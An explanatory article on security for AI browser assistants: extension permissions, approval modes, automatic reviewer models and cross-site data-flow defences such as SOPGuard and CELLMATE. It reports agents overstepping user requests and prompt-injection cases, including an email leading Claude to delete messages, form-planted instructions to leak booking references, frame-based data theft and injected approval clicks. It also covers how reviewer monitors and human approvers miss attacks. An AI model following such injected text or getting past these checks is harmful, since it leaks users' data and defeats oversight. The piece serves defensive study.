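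That browser starts without the user's logins, but users can import cookies, the small files that keep them signed in, from another browser. Anthropic allows this by default on Team and Enterprise plans. If an administrator later turns off importing, the change can take up to an hour to reach an app that is already running. Cookies already imported stay until they expire or the user clears them. To stop the assistant completely, the user has to stop the task and check every way it can reach their accounts, including connectors to services such as email.

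### Scripts already in the page

Pausing an extension may also leave its code running in pages that were already open. According to Chrome's *chrome.scripting* reference page, cancelling an extension's instructions to inject a script into future pages doesn't remove copies already injected. In an old comment on the bug report *Content script CSS should be removed when disabling an add-on*, drugan says that Chrome content scripts keep running after the user disables the extension.

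More recent developer advice is consistent with this. A 2023 reply in *Ramifications of using chrome.scripting.executeScript*, a discussion among extension developers, describes "orphaned" scripts that keep running in a page but can't connect to the new copy of the extension. *Handling Updates*, from the documentation for the extension-building toolkit WXT, tells developers to make their scripts stop any remaining work themselves.

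An orphaned script is mostly harmless if the extension's developer is honest. It can still read the page's DOM, but it can no longer reach the worker that would send the text to a server. A malicious developer could write a script that sends the text out directly, using any requests the page's security rules allow.

In the example above, the user turned off the extension before opening the clinic portal, so Chrome did not add the extension's script to the page. Someone who opens the portal before remembering the extension should turn it off and then refresh the page.

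Microsoft built this refresh into a pause it tested for Edge. gHacks' *Microsoft Edge is getting an option to pause extensions on sites* reports that the command paused every extension on the site, reloaded the page and displayed a reminder at the top. Users couldn't pause just one extension. Winaero's *Microsoft Edge lets you to pause all extensions on sensitive sites* describes another setting, which automatically paused extensions on pages where users are asked for payment details. That setting would have helped at the shop's checkout, but not with the clinic's test results, where patients aren't asked for a card number.

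Microsoft never released that version. In May 2025, it began testing a simpler switch for all extensions on a site (Windows Central, *Microsoft resurrects Edge extension feature years after scrapping its last test*). The user has to click a refresh button for the switch to take effect (Windows Report, *Microsoft Edge Now Lets You Enable or Disable Extensions for Specific Sites*), so someone who overlooks the button may think they have paused extensions that are still running.

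Some extensions have their own pause button, such as the large on/off switch that Windows Central describes in the ad blocker uBlock Origin. The button is convenient, but it provides no protection if an intruder controls the extension, and the same is true of any rule in the extension's own code.

### Features that can't wait for a click

The main objection to click-to-read access is that some features are useful only if they run without a click. A writing assistant has to be present when the user starts typing, and a tool that warns about scam pages does little good if the user has to suspect the page before clicking.

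Makers of these tools often ask users to give up the restriction. Clay, which sells software for keeping track of contacts, tells Safari users to choose "Always Allow on Every Website" so that its extension can recognise when a page relates to someone they know. It says this also prevents repeated prompts.

Repeated prompts are a problem. In *Extension permissions ask results in constant pop up*, a user of the Orion browser complained that setting an extension to "Ask" produced a request on every page, which made the setting practically unusable. The user found Safari's version easier because it waited for a click on the extension. An Orion representative replied that many features respond to events as a page loads, so permission granted afterwards might come too late and leave the user wondering why nothing happened.

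This objection is strong for tools that must run everywhere, but most of what AI extensions do doesn't require that. Summarising a page or answering a question about it already begins with a request, so requiring a click adds almost no work for the user. A feature that adds answers to Google searches needs standing access to Google's search site, but the extension could still wait for a click everywhere else. Asking for a permission when the user first tries the feature that needs it may also help the developer. Extension Workshop's *Requesting the right permissions*, Mozilla's advice for developers, argues that users are more likely to agree at that point because they can see what the permission is for.

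### Whether people change the setting

A default matters most if few people change it, and there is little public evidence about how many do. Google's announcement of its new menu gives no usage figures, but the menu's stated purpose, to make existing controls easier to discover, suggests that Google thought many users hadn't found them. In Firefox, access was off at first, and enough people failed to turn it on that developers complained and Mozilla changed the default. Neither case is a measurement, but both suggest that most people keep the setting they start with.

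A pause is probably a weak protection for most users, because it works only if they remember it before each sensitive page. Users who forget to resume soon notice that the assistant isn't working, but those who forget to pause see no sign of a problem. If access is off by default, a user who forgets to turn it on loses a feature but keeps their data private. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing access by default, and it favours "on click" over a pause wherever the assistant's job allows it.

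People who tire of permission prompts may grant permanent access to everything, which leaves them no better protected than Chrome's default does. Before Firefox changed its installation prompt, one of its developers described a compromise in *Offer optional host permissions for MV3 during install flow*. Users would choose which sites an extension could access, and Firefox would tick the boxes in advance only for extensions that asked for a limited number of sites, probably up to six or ten. A translation tool for two websites would have worked immediately, while an assistant that asked for the whole web would have had no access until the user granted it.

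## Permission for single actions and who approves them

Someone who lets an assistant read their bank statement hasn't necessarily agreed to let it move money. Chrome can't enforce this distinction, because a host permission lets an extension both read and change a page. The extension's vendor has to build any separation between reading and acting.

Per-action permissions limit what an assistant may do on a site it can already reach, such as reading, clicking, typing, downloading files, logging in or buying something. A person who wants a summary of a bank statement needs the assistant to read the page but not to press "Transfer". If one permission covers both, a hidden instruction can cause the assistant to transfer money when the task only required reading.

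Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that software should decide whether to allow each action when the model requests it, instead of relying on broad access granted at the start. A valid login shows that the assistant can act in an account, but not that the user asked for a given action.

An assistant may have to click just to read something, such as the next page of search results, but a click can do anything from opening a menu to signing a contract. A useful permission rule therefore has to refer to consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and software has to work out the consequence of each click.

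Sorting actions by consequence is difficult even with good information. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort software tools by consequence from their names and descriptions. In a simulation of rules that banned one type of action, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. Sorting clicks is probably harder, because a button on a web page often has only a short label, which the page's author chose.

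### Claude in Chrome's three modes

Anthropic lets users of Claude in Chrome choose how much Claude asks:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts.
- In "Automatically approve", a safety check reviews each action and blocks any that look unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. This is the default in the newer side panel.
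- In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't ask and nothing checks its actions.

Manual approval works differently in the two versions of the side panel. In the older one, Claude turns the user's request into a plan that lists the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks before using any other site. The newer panel has no plan, so the user approves actions one at a time or allows all actions on a website.

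Approving a plan has a security advantage over approving single actions. Claude writes the plan at the start, when it has usually read little beyond the current tab, so a hostile page it opens later can't add to the plan's list of sites without a new request to the user.

In every mode, Claude must get the user's consent before changing permission settings, granting authorisations (such as letting another app into an account), entering potentially sensitive information or deleting things permanently. Downloads have weaker protection because they aren't on this list, though Claude asks before downloading a file even on a site where the user has chosen "always allow".

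Anthropic prohibits other actions outright, including purchases, financial trades, creating accounts and handling credit card data. It also prohibits Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content". Ordinary code couldn't enforce the last rule, because it would have to detect whether an action originated from a page or from the user. The prohibition therefore depends on a model's judgement, which prompt injections are designed to subvert.

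The lists also change. In late August 2026, Anthropic still prohibited permanent deletion, but by November Claude could do it with the user's consent. This helps people who want their spam folder emptied, but the user, rather than a ban, now has to stop the "mailbox hygiene" attack from Anthropic's first trial, in which a hostile email got Claude to delete messages.

OpenAI's cloud browser, which ChatGPT operates on a remote computer, isn't an extension, but it shows how a vendor can separate access to a site from permission to act on it. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that users who have allowed a website must still approve important actions there. ChatGPT is meant to ask before any step that is hard to reverse or creates a commitment, such as a booking or payment. In the Chrome extension, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT always asks before downloading or uploading files.

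| Action | Claude in Chrome | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Use a new site | Depends on the mode | Asks by default |
| Download a file | Asks in manual mode, even on a site with standing approval | Chrome extension asks |
| Enter a password | Needs consent, or a password manager fills it in | Cloud browser has the user fill in a separate form |
| Delete permanently | Needs consent in every mode | Cloud browser asks before steps that are hard to reverse |
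| Buy something | Prohibited | Cloud browser asks |

Anthropic's ban on purchases is safer for people who approve prompts without reading them, but OpenAI's approach lets the assistant finish more of the tasks people want done. Both depend on software to detect purchases.

### Logging in without showing the model the password

An assistant can be logged in to a site without seeing the user's password. With 1Password for Claude, the password manager fills in the login form directly. Anthropic says that the user's passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context, which would prevent a hidden instruction from making Claude reveal them.

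The arrangement requires a Mac with both companies' desktop apps and browser extensions, and Anthropic leaves it off by default for organisations. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user types the password into a secure form that sends it straight to the remote browser. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the website's address.

This protects the password, but once the login succeeds, the assistant has a signed-in session and can read or change whatever its other permissions allow. OpenAI keeps the session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. One-time codes can still reach the model through the user's inbox, as they did in Zenity's demonstration.

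### Do people see and understand the prompt?

Human approval relies on a person to catch what the model misses. They have to see the approval prompt, understand it, tell a hijacked step from one the task needs, and keep checking after many harmless requests. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from coding agents and simulations, not browser extensions, but the person's job is much the same.

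Many people never see permission prompts because they have turned them off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent could act without asking.

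An agent that controls the browser can also press an approval button itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) examines a setting in which injected text leads the agent to accept a website's consent screen that no person sees. Anthropic's rule that an agent needs the user's consent to grant authorisations addresses this case.

People may see a prompt without understanding it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem back to research by Felt and colleagues in 2012, which found that few people noticed or understood the permissions that phone apps requested at installation. When people approve an agent's actions, the prompt may also leave out the fact that makes an action wrong.

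Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks the user for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to notice anything wrong.

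Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help by dividing 80 volunteers among four designs. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original rule and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
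| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made fewer mistakes when they had more information. It is uncertain whether the combined statement helped more than the log, because the estimated difference is compatible with no effect. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. At 100 prompts a day, they would spend about 55 minutes reading instead of 27, and few people would accept that from a tool meant to save them time on email.

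### Can they recognise a hijacked step, and keep looking for one?

People are poor at noticing when an AI assistant has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents in nine realistic scenarios. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased an assistant's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants perceived the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. In some scenarios, technical experts did worse than other participants, apparently because they watched the agent's process rather than its output.

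This is a harder test than an approval prompt, since often nothing prompted participants to be suspicious at a particular moment. Li and colleagues also found that some warnings made people trust the agent more. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made it easy to check whether something was wrong.

Yan's main experiment did use prompts. Participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who decided on each action individually allowed those seven 40.3% of the time. Some of the seven were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Without that call, the rate falls to about 32%, but roughly a third of the group still let the assistant read private messages or recent bank transactions that the task didn't require.

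Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, and Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. Still, an "ask" rule postpones the decision until the user is busy and the assistant has already proposed an answer.

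Users also become less attentive as they see more permission prompts. Claude Code's users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic, but most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

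Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description. But they had been told to act as reviewers, and half of their requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and saw one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary browsing. They weren't working on their own projects, though, and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting their own inbox.

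Tang and Chen's *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human supervision helped screen-operating agents avoid manipulative web pages, but it also tired the supervisors and narrowed their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step, which works only when harm develops slowly enough to stop.

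People also examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject many of those plans over the approach rather than security, but the rejections show that people read them. Unfortunately, the newer side panel in Chrome has dropped plans.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a reviewer will read every request when there are five, but will just keep clicking "Approve" by the three-hundredth. The paper models this fatigue rather than measuring it, but the model agrees with Anthropic's experiment.

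Coding agents can cut permission prompts by working in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where mistakes do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84%. A browser extension can't do the same, because people install it to work in their real accounts.

### Letting a second model approve

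Vendors have begun to use a second model for routine approvals. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic mainly cites an experiment with paid testers, in which the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The reviewer stopped 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, and people stopped six that the reviewer had allowed. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for the change, since agents get more work done when they don't stop to ask for approval.

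Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the reviewer reasons through the same material before deciding.

The second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but it also let more bad ones through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the quick check missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work isn't permission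 to overwrite its history.

Missing 17% is a large improvement for someone who had been skipping all approvals. Anthropic conceded that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but the later experiment suggests that few people keep checking that carefully for long.

Automatic review also uses computing power. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra work. Later that month, its guide to the Chrome extension still included a warning that the automatic mode used more of a user's allowance than the other modes, but the warning was gone by November.

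The reviewer often sends doubtful decisions back to a person, which brings back the problems described above. In a third group in Yan's study, a model handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and the 44 participants approved 46.1% of them.

### When the reviewer reads the same page

One model may be a poor check on another because the same text can fool both. If a web page persuades Claude that the user wants some emails deleted, it might also persuade the reviewer.

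Anthropic hides that text from the reviewer. Suppose a file tells Claude to post the user's passwords to a web address "for validation". The reviewer doesn't see the file, only an attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which the user didn't request. Anthropic also hides Claude's explanations, because a hijacked model could offer a persuasive excuse. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) supports this precaution. It tested a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote, and accurately displaying the action gave no protection until the researchers removed the agent's explanation.

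This defence is weaker in a browser. The automatic check in Claude in Chrome can see the latest screenshot, which it needs to interpret a click at a given point on the screen. But a screenshot can contain the attacker's words, so the check is exposed to some of the same untrusted content as the model it reviews. It would still not be exposed to instructions that are invisible on the screen, but it would see a visible message like the "mailbox hygiene" email.

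A reviewer can also see too little to judge whether an action is safe. OpenAI's cloud browser has an "Auto approve" setting under which ChatGPT checks a website's address and asks the user only if it seems unsafe. An attacker has little room to put persuasive text in an address, but ChatGPT can't tell from a familiar address what strangers have posted on the site.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much automatic review reduces successful attacks. In 720 attempts, no attack succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. Without it, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. Trajectory Labs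 used its own connection to the browser, so the results don't measure either company's Chrome extension.

### Permission that widens only when a task needs it

Under both kinds of approval, the assistant already has a power and needs permission to use it. Another approach is to withhold the power until the task requires it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested software that predicts from a task's description which permissions it needs. On tasks from an invented company, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the exposure, weighted by risk. Adding the prediction removed 84.4%. However, 21% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed, more than double the limit Noyan had set for practical use. The steps a task will require often can't be predicted at the start, so a fixed set of permissions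 will sometimes be too small.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink during the task. The agent starts with a small baseline. It can gain further permissions for a limited time, up to a boundary its owner has set, and each temporary grant uses part of a budget that refills gradually. When a grant expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to the baseline.

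Above all this is a ceiling that no budget can buy past. It forbids one session from combining untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. As a session gets closer to that combination, permissions become more expensive. If *φ* is the share of the three elements already present, the cost per minute is:

(total weight of the borrowed permissions) ÷ (1 − *φ*)

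Repeated requests raise the charge further. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, reading has a weight of 1 and writing a weight of 3. For a coding agent that has read untrusted public comments, the charge for reading a project's code is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. If the agent also wants to write to the public project, two of the three elements are present, and the charge rises to 4 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 units for borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes. The total falls to 93 units if the agent reads first, borrows write permission only when it has found the fault, and gives both permissions back after the repair.

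The agent can see how much each action counts against its limits and choose a route that counts less, but the limits don't depend on its cooperation. In a second example, an attacker uses a comment to tell the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private projects, but its limits stop it from publishing anything. The ban continues after that access ends, because the code may still be in the model's context. The owner gets one strange request for 22 more projects, which is much easier to recognise as an attack than 22 separate prompts.

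These figures come from a simulation with values that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration, and nobody has yet shown that agents respond sensibly to such prices. The ceiling would also stop a browser assistant from replying to email, because an inbox contains both untrusted content and sensitive data. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve single exceptions, which brings back the permission prompt, but ideally only where it matters.

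The scheme also needs a component that issues every permission and that the agent can't bypass. If the vendor built that component into the extension, it would restrain a hijacked model, but an intruder who controlled the code could get around it, as with the extension's other rules.

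## Limiting what an assistant can carry from one site to another

An allowlist can't stop a leak between two sites that are both on it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find their flight number in an airline's confirmation email at `mail.example` and enter it in a conference's travel form at `forms.example`. The task needs both sites, and both are on the allowlist.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to fill in a form with details from a flight confirmation on another site, and the form's owner has added a line telling assistants to paste the whole confirmation into the "Notes" box. If the assistant follows this instruction, the owner gets the booking reference, which together with a surname is often enough to change or cancel a flight. Site restrictions don't prevent this, because the assistant has visited only permitted sites and typed only into a form the user asked it to fill in.

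### Why the same-origin policy doesn't stop it

The same-origin policy doesn't stop this leak because it limits scripts, and the leak doesn't need one. When the assistant types text from the email into the form, the browser treats it like text the user typed. Browsers have always let people copy text from one site to another because the person has chosen to do it, but an assistant can do the same without anyone choosing it.

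In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how far AI assistants can carry information from one site to another. They examined seven products in January and February 2026, including Atlas both with and without its agent mode. They put test pages on separate domains, each with a fact about an invented person called Alice, and asked the assistants questions that drew on several pages or on frames within a page.

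| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Types when the user asks | Carries chat between tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | Past chats |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Past chats |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Current and past chats |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Current chat, with permission |
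| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | Current chat |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Past chats |

An assistant can leak the booking reference on its own only if it can keep text from one site and type it on another. Atlas, Gemini, Claude and Comet could do both, while Firefox's assistant could do neither. It received page text only when the user clicked "Summarize page", and that text excluded embedded frames.

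Claude for Chrome, the only extension in the study, was in some respects the most powerful product. It read what the user had typed into a page, including passwords displayed as dots. It was the only product that ran JavaScript at the researchers' request, both on the page and inside a frame from another site. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with it for this reason.

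In Atlas's agent mode, the researchers completed the theft in both directions. A page stole text from a frame embedded in it, and a frame stole text from the page around it. Theft by a frame is the greater practical worry because many advertisements are frames. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the abilities the attack needs, but the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them, and hadn't set out to develop a sophisticated one. Those products relied on the model's resistance to injection to prevent the kind of theft between sites that the same-origin policy prevents for scripts.

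Chat memory can cause harm even without an injection. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawing on earlier chats and pages. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site with a false telephone number, the assistant might later have given the user that number as the bank's.

These findings describe products as they stood in early 2026. Claude for Chrome, for instance, now saves conversations to the user's account, which it didn't appear to do then. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded in detail to the researchers' reports. OpenAI declined its report, and Anthropic had not replied when the study came out.

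### How often data crosses between sites

SOPBench, a June 2026 benchmark described in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measures how often an assistant moves private data to the wrong site. It combines ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as email, banking and pharmacy accounts, with five possible destinations (X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms) to make 50 pairs. In each run, the user first asks the assistant to do something with private information on one page, then asks for something harmless on another, such as posting a comment. The second page contains an injected instruction to write the private information there. A run counts as a violation only if the assistant writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

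The five products tested were two older research agents, VisualWebArena and SeeAct, and three AI browsers, BrowserOS, Comet and Atlas. None was an extension, so the violation rates can't be taken as rates for any extension. However, an extension that keeps text from one site in its context and types on another has the same weakness.

With handwritten injections, violation rates for the three open-source products ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the pair of sites and the model. The 3% rate was for BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaking data from a personnel site to Reddit. That rate rose to 49% when another model repeatedly rewrote the injections to make them more effective, and the lowest rate for any pair was then 31%.

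The researchers had to operate Comet and Atlas by hand, so they ran each pair only three times per model. Three runs give little information about a single pair. Even if none of them leaked, the true leak rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Results pooled across pairs are more reliable. Atlas leaked in 99 of its 150 runs, or 66%.

Google Forms was among the worst destinations. In the email-to-form pair, which matches the conference example, Atlas and all three versions of Comet leaked in every run, 12 in total. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 also leaked in every run. An attacker who owns a form writes the entire page, and an instruction to supply information looks normal there.

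The researchers also tested BrowserOS without any attacker. They embedded a page with private data in a frame on a public page, then asked the agent to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. The private data ended up in the box every time, with all three models. When the agent visited two separate, clean pages in turn, it carried no data from one to the other. The frame test is somewhat artificial, because few email or insurance sites allow other sites to frame them, but it shows that an ordinary request can leak data when an assistant ignores who supplied each part of a page.

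Detecting hostile pages would be a simpler defence than tracking data, but the five detectors tested weren't good enough. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of injected pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of injected pages.

### Agent Origin Sets: limiting which sites a task can touch

Google's answer is to decide, for each task, which sites Chrome's built-in agent may use. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls these lists Agent Origin Sets. An origin can be read-only, so that Gemini may take in its content, or read-writable, so that Gemini may also click and type there. In the conference example, the full design would work like this:

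1. Gemini's planning model proposes to use `mail.example` and `forms.example`.
2. A gating function decides whether each origin is relevant to the task. It never sees page content, so a web page can't persuade it directly.
3. Chrome makes the mail site read-only and the form read-writable.
4. Gemini reads the email. If the page contains an advertisement in a frame from an origin outside the lists, Chrome doesn't send that frame to the model.
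5. Gemini fills in the form. If it tries to open another site, a separate model checks whether that site is relevant before Chrome goes there.

Chrome also restricts web addresses that the model writes itself to known, public ones, because an invented address could contain stolen data.

These limits would stop the form from sending Gemini to the user's bank or getting it to forward emails. But they wouldn't stop Gemini from pasting the booking confirmation into the "Notes" box. The mail site is readable and the form is writable, and the design allows data to pass from readable origins to writable ones. Otherwise, the agent couldn't enter the flight number either.

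Chrome has other checks that might catch the paste. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal, but it receives only metadata about the action. Typing into the form serves that goal, so the critic would have to detect that this particular text doesn't. The agent is also meant to pause before consequential steps, such as making a payment or sending a message.

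Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, without a separate list for reading. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other sites a few weeks after Google had described hiding unrelated ones. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described Chrome as limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task".

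### SOPGuard: labelling data with its origin

SOPGuard, from the same researchers as SOPBench, tracks the data rather than the agent's route. It labels everything the agent reads and checks the labels before the agent writes.

When the agent opens the airline's email, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with the label `mail.example`. The label has to survive rewording, because an assistant rarely copies a page word for word. Each time the agent produces a new piece of text, SOPGuard therefore asks the model which stored items it used, and gives the new text all of their labels. If text *x* draws on items with the label sets *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on, then:

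*O*(*x*) = *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ …

A sentence that combines the email with the form's instructions would carry two labels, `mail.example` and `forms.example`. Before the agent types it into a page, SOPGuard compares the sentence's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops and shows the user a pop-up with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons.

SOPGuard would catch the attempt to paste the confirmation, because the text carries the mail site's label. It would also interrupt the agent when the agent enters the flight number, as the user wants it to do. The pop-up names the two origins involved. If it shows nothing else, the user would have to examine the text itself to tell the legitimate request from the theft.

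When the researchers built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, the violation rate on SOPBench fell to 0.00, including in the frame test, so no private data crossed from one site to another without a request for approval. The rate doesn't measure how often people would approve a theft, because SOPBench counts any transfer the user approves as authorised.

SOPGuard made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer and had no statistically detectable effect on the agent's success on four sets of tasks. It also makes the agent more expensive to run, because the model has to work out the labels.

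Its main weakness is that an injected instruction could mislead the model that assigns the labels, for example by claiming that the text it is about to type came only from the form. When the researchers tested this, handwritten instructions had almost no effect, while optimised ones raised the violation rate slightly and took far more attempts to develop. Without an attack, the labels were fairly accurate. For text that drew on two to ten origins, the overlap between the predicted and correct labels averaged at least 0.955 out of 1 for GPT-5.4 and o3. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did less well, so a vendor that used a cheaper model would get weaker protection.

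### CELLMATE: limiting what the agent can do on each site

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) controls the requests that reach websites. Clicks are hard to sort by consequence, but the network requests they cause are much easier to sort because each has an address and a type.

CELLMATE relies on each website to publish an "agent sitemap" that describes what its requests do. On Amazon, for example, one kind of request to an address containing `place-order` would mean "place an order". The site or another trusted party then writes rules that can allow an action, forbid it or allow it under a condition, such as a total of no more than $50.

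When the user gives the agent a task, a language model identifies which sites the task needs and selects the smallest set of rules that allows it. The model receives only the user's task and the prewritten rules, not the pages, so text injected into a page can't influence the selection. After the user confirms the rules, CELLMATE checks every request and blocks any that the rules don't allow.

For the conference task, CELLMATE might allow the agent to read email and submit one response to the form. The agent couldn't delete or forward messages, or open the user's bank website. But if the agent puts the booking reference in the "Notes" box and submits the form, CELLMATE allows it because submitting the form is a permitted action. Meng and colleagues say that CELLMATE doesn't track where the data in a request came from and can't prevent the misuse of permitted actions.

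CELLMATE is strong against attacks that need a forbidden action. To test this, the researchers scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, assuming that an attacker had full control of the agent. The attacks included deleting a project and adding an intruder as a collaborator. The user had asked the agent only to comment on an issue or upvote it, and CELLMATE blocked all 12. It made a series of pages take 7.25% to 15% longer to load, with larger delays for longer sitemaps.

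The table below shows how the three designs would handle different steps in the conference example, assuming Chrome uses both of its origin sets.

| Step | Agent Origin Sets | SOPGuard | CELLMATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the airline's email | Allowed | Allowed, with a label | Allowed |
| Enter the flight number in the form | Allowed | Asks the user | Allowed |
| Paste the confirmation into "Notes" | Allowed, unless another check objects | Asks the user | Allowed |
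| Forward the email to a stranger | Blocked | Allowed, as the text stays on the mail site | Blocked |
| Open the user's bank | Blocked if judged irrelevant | Allowed, but with labels on what the agent reads | Blocked |

SOPGuard is the only design that detects the theft, but it offers the least protection against the last two actions. A vendor could combine it with either of the other designs, since its labels control where data goes and the others control which sites and actions the agent can use.

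### Who decides which sites a task needs?

Limits for each task are only as good as the decision about what the task requires. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome determines which origins are relevant, or how well that decision holds up against malicious input. The gating function can't read page content, but it considers origins proposed by the planning model, which has read the pages. A hostile page could therefore lead the planning model to propose a plausible-sounding site. In the conference example, a fake "airline check-in" site might seem relevant if judged by the task alone.

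CELLMATE avoids this by choosing the sites before the agent reads anything, but the user has to name them, so it accepts "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" and rejects "purchase a coffee maker". In tests, language models usually identified the sites correctly. The lowest accuracy was 93.1%, for GPT-5.1 on tasks that named one site. When GPT-5.1 was wrong, it tended to leave a site out, which stops the task but doesn't expose data. Each of the three models tested chose the right rules for shopping, travel and software sites on at least 94% of tasks.

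Naming every site in advance works for a form or a purchase, but not for research, where the user wants the assistant to find sites they don't know about. Such tasks need a gate that can add origins during the task, with the risk that a page influences which ones it adds.

CELLMATE also depends on websites to write accurate sitemaps and keep them up to date. The researchers compare this work with maintaining security settings and documentation, which developers already do, but Iqbal notes that websites have been slow to adopt even established security mechanisms. A site's rules also offer little protection if the attacker owns the site, as in the conference example.

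### Tasks that need data to cross

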